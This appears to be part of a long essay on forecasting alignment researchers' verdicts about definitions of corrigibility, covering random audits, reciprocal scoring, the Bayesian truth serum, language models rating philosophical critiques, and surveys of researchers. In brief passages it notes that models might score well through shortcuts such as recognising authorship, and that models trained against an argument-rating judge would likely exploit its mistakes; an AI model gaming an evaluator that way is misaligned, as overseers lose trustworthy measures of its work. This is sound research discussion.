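Under the rule above, one question takes fifteen experts eight hours each, or 120 hours in total. Two hundred questions would take 24,000 hours, and a predictor would be unnecessary if the panel answered them all.

In a random audit, the organiser collects forecasts on all two hundred questions and only then draws, say, ten for the panel to judge. Judging those ten takes 1,200 hours. Forecasters don't know which questions the organiser will draw, so they can't save their effort for those. Each question has a 5% chance of counting, which multiplies every expected score by 0.05 but doesn't change which forecast has the highest expected score. As Lehmann points out, a proper scoring rule therefore still works when a question might not be checked. One could pay people for honest forecasts of whether ten scientific findings will replicate, even with only enough money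 to repeat one study. Forecasters who predicted the judgments of the researcher Elizabeth Van Nostrand worked under this kind of audit.

The audit weakens the incentive to work hard unless the organiser raises the stakes. Suppose forecasters earn or lose $1,000 for each point of Brier score, and an hour's reading would improve a forecaster's expected score by 0.04. The hour is worth $40 if the panel is certain to judge the question, but only $2 if the chance is 5%. Raising the stakes to $20,000 a point on the audited questions restores the $40 at the same expected cost, but forecasters' possible gains and losses are then much larger, which makes the problem with risk worse.

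The draw also has to be unpredictable. If the organiser picked the ten most interesting questions after seeing the forecasts, forecasters would neglect the dull ones, and their scores on those ten would not show how well they had forecast the rest. Important questions can have a higher chance of selection, as long as every question has some chance and the organiser adjusts for the difference when averaging the scores.

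With an audit, expert time no longer limits how many questions people can ask, but it still limits how much they can learn about the predictor's accuracy. Suppose the panel judges ten questions that each had a 70% forecast. If the predictor is perfectly calibrated, the panel will endorse between five and nine about 92% of the time. If the predictor's 70% forecasts come true only half the time, the number of endorsements will still fall in that range about 62% of the time, so ten verdicts do little to distinguish the two cases, and adding thousands of unaudited questions wouldn't help.

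### Scoring forecasters against one another

A random audit requires a panel that can meet. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for questions that nobody can check, such as how many lives a policy would have saved if a government had adopted it. The organiser divides forecasters with strong records into two separate teams and pays each forecaster according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. In the corrigibility example, forecasters on both teams would give a probability that the five conditions are adequate. Each team would in effect be the other's panel, except that its members would also be trying to predict the other team's median.

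It isn't obvious why this should produce anything better than a guess at popular opinion. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. If they all give the same answer, nobody gains by switching, so each answer is an equilibrium and the three could settle on zero.

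Now suppose Anna always does the serious work, Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group does, and they all expect serious work to lead everyone to the same number. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work themselves, so 500 million is the only equilibrium left.

The paper also gives a more general model. Each forecaster receives a clue about the true value θ, and more effort e makes the clue more precise. If f is the person's forecast and f̄ is everyone's average, the forecaster's payoff is

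U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e),

where α is how much the person cares about the truth, π is the size of the reward for agreement and C(e) is the cost of effort. The best forecast is a weighted average of the person's estimates of the truth and of the group's answer:

f = (α E[θ] + π E[f̄]) / (α + π).

The model assumes that the clues are unbiased and have independent errors. A forecaster's own clue is then the best available guide both to the truth and to what others will say, so the forecaster reports it. A bigger reward makes forecasters work harder, which makes the average of their reports more accurate.

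That assumption excludes shared error. If every clue is off by the same amount, the forecasts will cluster around the wrong value and the forecasters will still collect their rewards. If one forecaster notices the mistake and knows that the others haven't, then by the formula above, that forecaster's best forecast removes only a fraction α/(α + π) of the error. This fraction is half when π equals α and a tenth when π is nine times α, so raising the reward makes the forecaster who noticed the mistake conform more closely to the others.

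Karger and colleagues suggest remedies for several ways the method could fail. Forecasters may expect the other team to be biased and copy the bias, so the organiser should recruit people with good track records. Friends on opposite teams may coordinate their answers, so team membership should be anonymous. Forecasters may also be lazy, so the organiser should require visible contributions to team discussions and perhaps have judges reward good explanations.

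They may also ignore information that they think the other team lacks. Lehmann illustrates this with two people who earn a reward if they give a photograph the same label. One who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the partner probably won't know the species. Karger and colleagues propose large teams as a remedy. If each of fifty people has an independent 10% chance of finding some piece of information, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This would work for an obscure article in a foreign language, but not for a shared blind spot.

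### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

In the first of the paper's two studies, people recruited online in June 2021 forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, the oil price, the temperature in New York and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each quantity, they gave a middle estimate and four other points describing their uncertainty. After exclusions there were 1,284 participants, plus 17 superforecasters.

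The researchers divided the 1,284 participants at random into three groups. They told one group that the five forecasters closest to the real outcomes would win $100 each, and another that the prizes would go to those closest to the superforecasters' answers. In a control group, the prizes went to people chosen at random. They then compared all the forecasts with what happened.

| Group | Median error, middle estimates | Median error, full distributions |
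|---|---|---|
| No scoring (433 people) | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring (428) | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Ordinary scoring against outcomes (423) | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters (17), scored against outcomes | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The errors are standardised so that zero is the control group's average, and lower is better. The control group's median is below zero because some very bad forecasts pull its average up. On the middle estimates, reciprocal scoring did about as well as ordinary scoring and clearly better than no scoring. On the full distributions, it did slightly worse than ordinary scoring, a statistically significant gap (p = 0.03).

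The result is encouraging, but the experiment was simpler than having two teams predict each other. Lehmann notes that participants were predicting a separate group that they had reason to think was more accurate than they were. The instructions also described the superforecasters as very accurate and told participants that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. Some of the improvement may have come from that advice. The design is fairly close to an expert question, where ordinary forecasters predict a respected panel, and the result shows that people who try to predict a good panel can end up with good answers.

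The second study used two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters each. In August 2020 they estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how thirteen policies or combinations of policies would change that number. The teams had no contact, yet they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020. But both teams underestimated the death toll. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was nearly 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but 317,000 people had died that year by late September. Other forecasts for 2020 were similarly low, so the error was hardly unique to reciprocal scoring, but the method did not reveal it.

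In a survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes deviated from them, by about 15% on average. Seven people said one reason was that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, "even if it was objectively inaccurate." If forecasters followed their own team's median on a question about corrigibility, the two teams could drift towards a familiar opinion that few forecasters would defend.

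### From temperatures to definitions

Success on short-term factual questions may not carry over to conceptual ones, partly because people who work carefully on a factual question tend to reach similar answers. Participants in the first study had a link to past data for every question, and anyone who looked up June temperatures in New York would arrive at roughly the same range. Harms and Gillen, however, have both worked hard on corrigibility and still disagree. When effort doesn't lead to a common answer, Bob may predict Anna's answer better by guessing her school of thought, even though he knows she is working hard.

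The participants also knew that the superforecasters had been accurate in the past, which gave them a reason to seek the truth as a way of matching the superforecasters' answers. No panel has a comparable record on definitions. A record on short-term questions also doesn't seem to settle whom to believe about long-term ones. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on 38 short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks.

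The same tournament suggests that predicting other people's opinions gets harder when the subject is contested. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither experts nor superforecasters persuaded the other group much, although participants had four months to discuss their forecasts and incentives to share their best arguments. People who were very worried about AI also overestimated how worried others would be about it in the long run. This is only indirect evidence about definitions, because existential risk is at least partly a factual matter, but many alignment researchers take part in the dispute.

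Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call scoring forecasts against real outcomes a gold standard and scoring them against other people's judgments a silver standard. They propose asking forecasters both what will happen and what another team will predict, so that organisers can eventually see how well the two scores agree. They would trust the silver standard only where this check shows it to be useful. Organisers could run the check only on the few conceptual alignment questions that later become testable.

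The expert question is still usable despite these problems, because organisers can score forecasters with an ordinary proper scoring rule whenever a real panel might meet. They should therefore prefer a random audit wherever they can afford one, and keep reciprocal scoring for panels that can't meet.

### Paying the panel for honest verdicts

An audit motivates forecasters to work hard, but it doesn't motivate panel members, who may skim the reading or vote for the answer that looks respectable. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, pays people for honest answers even when nobody can check them. Each member gives an answer and predicts how the other members' answers will divide. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than the members predicted.

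For example, suppose the only choices are "adequate" and "inadequate". If panel members predicted on average that 25% would answer "inadequate", and 40% do, those who chose it each score ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. The other 60% answered "adequate", which members had predicted 75% would choose, so they each score ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. (The full rule uses a geometric average and adds a score for the predictions.) The rule relies on people treating their own opinion as some evidence of what others think, so someone who privately doubts a definition should expect doubt to be more common than the panel as a whole predicts. Under reciprocal scoring, the same person would have a reason to hide the doubt.

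The serum assumes that members start from the same expectations and learn from their own opinions in the same way, and the original version needs a large panel. Members can also collude for higher payments. If they all overlook a flaw, their honest reports will be mistaken.

There is little evidence that it works. In most of the experiments that Lehmann reviews, researchers told people that honest answers would earn them the most, without explaining the scoring. This often made people more truthful, regardless of the formula used to calculate the payments. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is not yet good enough to recommend any of the more than 25 such mechanisms for practical use.

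## How accurately expert judgments can be predicted

An organiser has to decide whether a predictor is worth building before any audit can measure its accuracy. Earlier attempts to predict experts give some idea of how accurate a predictor might be, although they tested different skills. In some, people or language models predicted a group's average opinion. In others, they predicted what a named person thinks, or how an expert would judge something the expert hadn't yet looked into. A predictor that guesses average opinions well might still be unable to forecast a panel's verdict on a new definition of corrigibility, because that requires anticipating reactions to new ideas.

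### Forecasting one researcher's verdicts

Elizabeth Van Nostrand is known for spot-checking claims in books. For an experiment in forecasting her judgments, she picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. One was that pre-industrial Britain's legal climate favoured industrialisation more than continental Europe's did. She spent three minutes on each claim and recorded a first estimate of its accuracy as a distribution from 0% to 100%. Forecasters then predicted the estimate she would give after about 45 minutes of research. She then chose eight of the ten claims at random and spent six hours researching them.

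The organisers recruited 19 forecasters from a mailing list of people interested in such experiments, and later repeated the exercise with online crowdworkers. They used a logarithmic score, which is zero for a perfect forecast and falls as the forecast gives less probability to the right answer. The average of the 19 forecasts scored about −0.5, roughly the score for giving a 70% chance to an event that then happens. The crowdworkers' forecasts and Van Nostrand's own first estimates both scored about −4, roughly the score for giving that event a 5% chance.

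Some of the improvement on her first estimates may have come from caution. Averaging several people's forecasts widens the spread, and a logarithmic score heavily penalises a narrow spread that misses. Most of the gain came from the first two forecasts on each question. The organisers thought the wider spread might explain this, but they also noted that one of the best forecasters had usually gone first.

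The comparison with the crowdworkers isn't quite fair either, because they put in less effort and didn't know whose judgment they were predicting. So it's unclear how much the 19 forecasters gained from knowing about Van Nostrand and how much from working harder.

The forecasters also influenced the verdicts. Before her research, Van Nostrand received the sources and arguments they had found, with their predictions and opinions removed. This saved her some time, but her evidence then overlapped with theirs, which probably made her easier to predict. She saw the predictions only after she had reached her conclusions, and she didn't change any of those conclusions.

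The organisers estimated that the forecasts cost 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly and provided 72% as much information per dollar. These figures imply that the forecasts provided about 86% as much information as her own research. The calculation treats her verdict as the truth, so it measures how well the forecasters predicted that verdict, not how much anyone learned about the Industrial Revolution.

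This is good evidence that outsiders can sometimes predict a careful researcher's judgments, at least on factual questions, where they can look up the same sources. Forecasters don't have that advantage when the question is how to define corrigibility.

### Predicting a change of mind

In July 2020, the research organisation Ought ran a contest on a topic closer to alignment. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah spent about 30 minutes estimating when most leading researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) would agree that at least one safety problem must be solved before anyone builds a superintelligent system. Entrants then posted arguments in a public thread and predicted how Shah would update his estimate after reading them all. The most accurate prediction won $200.

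Shah's opinion didn't change much. His probability that most of these researchers already agreed rose from 0.1% to 3%, and his probability that they would agree only after 2100, or never, rose from 35% to 40%. The first increase was partly a correction. When an entrant questioned the 0.1%, Shah replied that it was far too confident and that he had remembered putting 1%.

The winner, Ethan Perez, started from Shah's estimate, multiplied the probability for 2020 to 2022 by four, raised the probabilities for the next two periods by 20% and 15%, and lowered those for all periods after 2040 by 10%. Perez lowered the probability for the period after 2100 when Shah raised it, but won partly because the other entrants had lowered it even more.

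Perez also kept his own opinion separate from his forecast. In the thread, he argued that Shah's dates should be about five years later, because researchers outside reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) rarely worry about safety. But most of the other comments were more optimistic than Shah, so Perez predicted that Shah would become more optimistic. Another entrant complained that people were neglecting the distinction between opinion and forecast, and that some were predicting implausibly large changes.

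Shah's replies help explain why it was reasonable to predict that he would change his estimate only slightly. He had already considered many of the arguments, and he said it was hard to know how to respond when someone gave a familiar consideration more weight. Perez's point about other fields was new to him. He accepted that it made early agreement less likely, but he didn't think it justified moving the whole estimate by five years.

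There is also a mathematical reason to expect small changes. If people update consistently, their current probability equals the average of the probabilities they might have after hearing new evidence:

P(H) = Σ P(e) P(H | e),

where the sum is over everything they might hear. Someone at 35% who sees an even chance of moving up to 45% must also see an even chance of moving down to 25%. A forecaster who knows no more than the expert should therefore predict no change on average. The entrants could read the new comments, which gave them a chance to do better, but a forecast of no change would also have been fairly close.

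One question about one person can't show much about anyone's forecasting ability, but it suggests that any test of a predictor should compare it with a forecast that panel members will repeat their published opinions. If they have published opinions of the five conditions, that forecast may be hard to beat. A predictor that seemed skilful on the old definition might have done little more than recall those opinions, which it couldn't do for a new definition.

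### Alignment researchers predicting one another

In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) had about 125 alignment researchers predict their own community's views. AE Studio, the company where all three work, recruited nearly all the respondents by posting on the forum LessWrong and donated $40 to charity for each eligible response. Respondents rated their agreement with statements of the form "I think X" on a five-point scale, and later rated "I think the community believes X" for the same statements, so that Berg and colleagues could compare the predictions with the actual answers.

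The respondents correctly predicted how the community would rank research directions. They expected the most enthusiasm for evaluations of AI systems and for interpretability (the study of what goes on inside those systems), less for having AI solve the alignment problem, and the least for theoretical work, including corrigibility.

They did worse on several other questions:

| Topic | What respondents predicted | What respondents thought |
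|---|---|---|
| AGI within five years | Most colleagues expect it | Most do not expect it |
| Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research | Colleagues see them as incompatible | Most reject this |
| Making alignment more multidisciplinary | Lukewarm support | More than 55% agree |
| The quality that makes a person most effective | High intelligence, by far | About 2.5 times fewer choose intelligence than predicted |

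On AGI and capabilities research, respondents were wrong about which way opinion leaned, so they would have predicted a majority vote incorrectly despite knowing the field. They may have heard more from colleagues with urgent or uncompromising opinions. The ranking of research directions is easier to observe because people can see which projects their colleagues join. These explanations are speculative, since the survey didn't ask respondents how they made their predictions.

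Some of these apparent errors may reflect who answered the survey. It asked about "the alignment research community as a whole", but Berg and colleagues could compare the predictions only with the opinions of people who had responded. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had worked in the field for two years or more. If senior researchers think differently and mostly ignored the survey, someone could have predicted the community's views correctly and still appeared wrong. A resolution rule that specifies which panel's answers count would avoid this problem.

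The survey is the most direct evidence here about predicting alignment researchers, but it covers only average opinions on familiar topics. No respondent gave a probability or predicted a particular colleague's views. The low rating for theoretical work doesn't show how the same people would judge a given definition of corrigibility, since someone can think a research direction is unpromising but a definition within it is sound.

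### Language models in the role of philosophers

Some studies in philosophy have tested whether language models can make such predictions. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) used an existing survey about scientific realism, the view that successful science describes the world as it really is. The survey asked 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science to rate their agreement with thirty statements on a scale from 0 to 100. The statements ranged from "Electrons exist" to the claim that unobservable objects are only useful fictions.

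Pizzochero and Dellaferrera told GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to play the role of each of the 535 people and complete the same questionnaire. The instructions gave each physicist's field, years of experience and type of research, and each philosopher's chosen position in the debate about realism. On average, the model's mean rating of a statement differed from the physicists' mean by 8.4 points and from the philosophers' mean by 8.9 points. The largest difference from the physicists' mean on any statement was 24.6 points.

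Whether 8.4 points is close enough depends on what the prediction is for. The team combined the answers into a realism score, on which the human physicists scored 4.3 points higher than the philosophers. The model correctly predicted that physicists would be more realist, but it underestimated their realism by 7.7 points and the philosophers' by 5.6. Both errors are larger than the difference between the two professions. The model also did no better with philosophers, which is a little surprising because it had information on their stated positions.

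The model also produced too little disagreement. Its ratings clustered in the middle of the scale, while people's ratings were spread out or bunched near one end. This can make a forecast of a vote wrong even when the predicted average is right. Suppose fifteen panel members rate a definition, any rating above 50 counts as a favourable vote, and the definition needs ten favourable votes to pass. If all fifteen rate it 60, it passes unanimously. If nine rate it 100 and six rate it 0, the average is still 60, but the definition fails with nine favourable votes.

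Pizzochero and Dellaferrera acknowledge that the match for individuals can be limited. This is understandable for physicists, since knowing that someone studies particles doesn't help much in predicting their views on useful fictions. A predictor has much more information about an alignment researcher who has written several essays on corrigibility.

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) tested whether experts could tell the philosopher Daniel Dennett's answers from those of the language model GPT-3 after it was trained further on his extensive writings. Dennett and the model each answered ten philosophical questions. When 25 experts on his work saw his answers mixed with the model's, they picked his 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

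The experts mistook a model's answer for Dennett's about half the time, which is impressive for a model of that generation. But the experiment tested whether the answers sounded like Dennett, and some of the model's answers misstated his views. An answer can use a philosopher's vocabulary and favourite examples and still reach the opposite conclusion. For a question we would put to an expert, the right conclusion would be more useful than a convincing imitation of the expert's style.

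### Predicting ratings of arguments

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest test of predicting verdicts on conceptual questions. It contains 951 critiques of positions in fields including AI safety, decision theory and ethics, rated by hand from 0 to 1. Raters judged how central the attacked point is to the position, how strongly the critique attacks it, and whether the critique is correct and clear, and they also gave an overall score. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of the critiques, and five other people rated some of them.

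One example is an argument that appears to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". All three experts who rated this critique scored it close to zero overall, because the premise is only about what somebody believes. A better critique is that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9 and praised its insight.

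To measure how far a model is from an expert, Cooper and colleagues combine the differences between their ratings. If Δ is the size of a difference, the loss for a reasonably clear critique is

0.5 Δ(overall) + 0.2 Δ(centrality × strength) + 0.1 Δ(clarity) + 0.1 Δ(correctness) + 0.05 Δ(dead weight) + 0.05 Δ(single issue).

The last two terms concern how much of the critique is irrelevant and whether it sticks to one point. On the Aunt Dahlia critique, Opus 4's loss against Cooper's ratings is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73. A second expert, Chi Nguyen, gave slightly higher marks than Cooper and has a loss of only 0.045.

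On the whole dataset, the best model was OpenAI's GPT-5. The comparison with Cooper's first ratings shows how it did against other experts:

| Expert | Critiques rated by both the expert and Cooper | Expert's loss | GPT-5's loss on the same critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

A rating from one of these colleagues was therefore a better guide to Cooper's opinion of a critique than a rating from GPT-5. But neither the colleagues nor GPT-5 was trying to predict Cooper's ratings. The colleagues gave their own opinions, and GPT-5 followed the same rating instructions as the experts. In effect, GPT-5 answered the direct question, "How good is this critique?", and Cooper and colleagues scored it as if it had answered the expert question. A model that had studied Cooper's earlier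 ratings might have done better.

GPT-5 seems to have been closer to the group's considered opinion than to one person's first impression. Four of the experts independently rated the same 52 critiques, two others rated some of them, and all six then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours. They agreed to change ratings only in response to arguments, not because others disagreed. GPT-5's loss was 0.169 against the average of the final ratings and 0.206 against Cooper's first ratings, but the margins of error overlap, and an average is often easier to predict than one person's ratings. The experts' first ratings differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127.

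The discussion resolved most of the large disagreements, many of which arose because raters interpreted a text differently or disagreed about how much detail a refutation needs. In one case, raters who held opposite views about a critique's conclusion still largely agreed on how strong the critique was. This supports the idea behind the dataset, that people can agree on an argument's quality more easily than on the answer to a philosophical question. However, the raters knew each other and worked on the same project, so a more varied panel might have agreed less.

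Only a few leading models had a lower squared error than a rule that gives every critique the dataset's average overall rating, which is a little above 0.3. Most of the models ranked critiques better than chance, but their ratings were too extreme or too high. An organiser who used the Brier score would have the same problem, and would need to recalibrate a model's forecasts before relying on them.

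To test only whether a model ranks critiques as Cooper does, Cooper and colleagues compared pairs of critiques of the same position. When a model prefers the critique Cooper rated lower, its error is the difference between his two ratings. The average error is 0.173 for random guesses, 0.152 for GPT-5-nano and 0.080 for the full GPT-5. GPT-5-nano was also the newest model in the test with physicists, where it came no closer to people's views than GPT-3.5 had. Since the full GPT-5 predicts Cooper's rankings much better than GPT-5-nano does, that result is weak evidence about larger models.

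Models may also have used shortcuts. Machine-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, and long critiques by the team are almost always strong, so a model could score well by recognising who wrote a critique, without following the argument.

### Training a model on experts' ratings

The dataset has since grown to 1,461 arguments against 560 positions, with 2,140 expert ratings, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A model's score on the benchmark is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, and the benchmark's creators estimate that the best achievable correlation is about 0.85. In August 2026, the benchmark became part of a set of three. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) justify the set in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* by arguing that much of the help people want from AI involves arguments without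 practical feedback.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to train a model to match the experts' ratings. The researchers had Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model, give each digit from 0 to 9 a probability of being the right rating, and took the average of the digits weighted by those probabilities. Training moved the probabilities towards the expert's rating, with some allowance for nearby digits because the experts are themselves uncertain.

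Training improved the model's performance on critiques it hadn't seen, in all five of the ways the researchers divided the data. It closed about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. In one division, the ordering error fell from 0.111 to 0.076, and longer training on only 262 critiques brought it to 0.053. Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.050 in a separate small test without such training. These errors are low compared with GPT-5's 0.080 in 2025, although the tests used different critiques.

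Much of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. Among critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, the model before training rated 29% of the machine-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones at 0.9 or higher. After training, it rated none of them that high. An untrained predictor might similarly overestimate how highly a panel would rate a fluent but empty definition, which would be a serious problem if AI systems wrote many of the proposals.

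To check whether the model had merely learned to recognise machine-written prose, the researchers reworded the critiques. The improvement remained. This rules out the possibility that the model had simply memorised phrases, but it could still be using features that rewording doesn't change, such as how an argument is organised.

They also expect trouble if people train other models to produce arguments that this one rates highly, because those models would probably learn to exploit its mistakes. Something similar could happen with expert questions if someone generated a thousand definitions and kept the one with the highest forecast of endorsement, since the predictor might well have misjudged that definition. The predictor could be accurate in an audit of ordinary proposals and still make this kind of error, so the organiser should also audit the definitions that people select because of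 their forecasts.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) also suggests that models can match experts about as well as experts match each other, at least on some kinds of argument. It compares a model with three experts on a standard collection of arguments. The rank correlations between the model and the experts were 0.45, 0.45 and 0.47, while those between pairs of experts ranged from 0.43 to 0.55. The model did as well as a fellow expert partly because the experts' judgments didn't predict each other very well. A correlation of 0.45 means, ignoring ties, that two judges put about 73% of pairs in the same order, when guessing would give 50%.

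### From arguments to whole definitions

The ratings of critiques cover part of what an expert question requires, because they record how experts react to particular arguments that no experiment can settle, some of them about AI safety. A verdict on a whole definition is probably harder to predict. Cooper and colleagues usually spent 5 to 15 minutes on a short critique that already stated the objection. Under the rule for the corrigibility example, panel members have eight hours, so a predictor would have to anticipate which objections they find in that time as well as how they judge them.

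An organiser could stay closer to the tested skill by asking the predictor about objections instead. For example, it could forecast whether most panel members would consider the construction-machinery case a strong and central objection to a proposed way of making an agent corrigible. The proposal's author would learn more from several such forecasts than from a single probability of endorsement. But the forecasts would cover only the objections somebody had thought to include, and panel members could agree about every objection and still disagree about whether the proposal is good enough.

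Experts have difficulty judging new ideas, and accurate predictions of their judgments would also reproduce their mistakes. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which researchers tried to say which of two research ideas would succeed, a question that experiments had already answered. The test used 45 pairs of ideas on topics including alignment and reasoning, with five researchers for each topic. The researchers struggled, although about two thirds of them had published on their topic. Even a perfect forecast of their answers would have been a poor guide to which ideas worked. They spent only about nine minutes on each answer, so a panel with more time might do better.

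A predictor can also be accurate on average and still fail on the ideas that matter most. The Van Nostrand experiment's organisers gave the example of an investor who funds one startup in a hundred. Forecasters who always predict a refusal are right 99 times out of 100 but miss the only investment that makes money. Likewise, if a panel endorses 5% of new definitions, a predictor that gives every definition a 5% chance is perfectly calibrated and has an excellent Brier score of 0.0475, but its forecasts don't help anyone choose which definitions to read. An audit therefore has to check whether endorsed definitions received higher forecasts than rejected ones. A random sample of ten definitions would contain no endorsed ones about 60% of the time.

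## What a forecast adds to a survey of researchers

Most alignment researchers answer email, so anyone who wants their judgment of a definition can ask them. A forecast of that judgment is worth having only if it does something a survey can't, or takes less time or money. Surveys of researchers have many problems, and a forecast helps with only some of them.

### A panel and a wider community

In 2026, CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning), an organisation that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, ran polls on disputed questions in alignment. Fourteen researchers privately rated fourteen statements on a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). CaML then put the same fourteen statements, plus one more, to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, who cast 1,444 votes.

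The two groups differed most over whether extra work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) is more important than extra work on x-risks (threats such as human extinction). The panel's average was +1.2 and the forum's was −1.2. The panel's fourteen answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.2, so their average has a standard error of 3.2/√14, or about 0.86. Even if CaML had drawn the panel at random, +1.2 would be weak evidence that researchers in general lean that way. The 2.4-point gap between the groups is less likely to be due to chance.

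The choice of panel members explains it better. Howie Lempel, a commenter on the forum, counted about five of the fourteen who seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, and at least two more who were especially concerned with suffering. Lempel doubted anyone would say that close to half of core alignment researchers work on these topics. CaML accepted the criticism. A different fourteen people might easily have leaned the other way.

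Respondents also read some statements in different ways. On the forum, "Non-human suffering is neglected by the AI safety community" produced the widest spread of votes. CaML suspects that people who agreed were comparing the community's attention to the issue with the moral stakes, while people who disagreed were comparing it with the general public's attention, in which case both could be right. CaML added clarifications to the polls after hearing from the panel, so the forum's readers saw slightly different text, which may account for some of the difference between the groups. A vote in the middle of the scale could come from someone who found the arguments balanced or from someone who had no idea.

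A perfect forecast of this fourteen-person panel's answers would also have been +1.2, so it would have had all the same faults.

### Experts who don't know the arguments

Surveying AI experts in general could avoid the dispute over CaML's panel, but many of them don't know the relevant ideas. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, of whom about two thirds were academics and only about ten were safety researchers. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of AI systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, and it is one of the main reasons to worry about corrigibility.

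People who knew the ideas also had different opinions. Among respondents who knew a fair amount about scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed with the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Another possible explanation is that people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. When Field gave respondents randomly chosen short passages to read, their opinions hardly changed. That is slight evidence against the unfamiliarity explanation, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test of what a proper education in the subject would do.

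Anyone who reports what "experts" think about corrigibility therefore has to decide how much someone must know to count as an expert. The safety researchers' agreement with the statement about turning AIs off averaged 1.29 on a five-point scale, and the academics' averaged 2.93. The average for Field's whole sample was 2.76. It would have been 2.11 if the sample had contained equal numbers of safety researchers and academics and each group's average had stayed the same.

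Field also got answers from only about one in ten people who received the survey. Those who didn't answer may have been less interested in AI safety, and we can't learn their views from the replies.

### Two dates for nearly the same event

A bigger survey would reduce the random error in CaML's and Field's results, but it wouldn't remove the effect of how the questions are worded. In October 2023, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

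An occupation is made up of tasks, so it's hard to see how the dates for tasks and occupations could both be right. Grace and colleagues also found a gap of more than sixty years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys, and they don't know what causes it. The question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

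The format of the question also affected the answers. Grace and colleagues gave half of the respondents a set of years and asked for the probability that machines would reach a milestone by each one. They gave the other half a set of probabilities and asked for the years. For the question about tasks, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 17 years.

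A predictor might be useful before a survey like this. It could forecast the answers to twenty versions of a question about corrigibility in a few minutes. If the forecasts differed widely, the organiser would know to rewrite the question or give different versions to different people. This would work only if the predictor had learned how people react to wording as well as what they believe. Even then, the organiser couldn't tell from the forecasts which version was the right one to ask.

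### When to ask and when to forecast

Somebody with one important question and a willing panel is better off asking the panel, because a forecast can only approximate its verdict and may not even be cheaper. In the Van Nostrand experiment, the organisers estimated that the forecasts cost 20% more than asking her directly. Collecting forecasts before the panel votes is still a good way to test a predictor.

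Forecasts are more useful when there are many questions and few experts. Under the rule for the corrigibility example, a verdict on one definition takes 120 hours of expert time, so a panel with 4,800 hours a year can judge forty. Suppose people and AI systems propose a thousand definitions in that year, and the panel would endorse fifty of them. If the organiser picks forty at random, the panel will find about two that it endorses. Suppose also that a predictor gives a high forecast to 60% of the definitions the panel would endorse and to 10% of the rest. Then 125 definitions get a high forecast, and the panel would endorse 30 of them. If the organiser picks forty at random from those 125, the panel will find nearly ten that it endorses.

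However, the other twenty definitions the panel would have endorsed get low forecasts. The panel will never see them unless the organiser sets aside some of the panel's time for definitions it is predicted to reject.

Forecasts also help early on, before anyone needs a verdict. An author with ten rough drafts of a definition can't ask fifteen researchers to spend a day on each. The author can instead use a predictor to estimate which draft the researchers would probably dislike least, then ask them to review only the final version. If the forecast is wrong, the author loses perhaps a week of work on the wrong draft.

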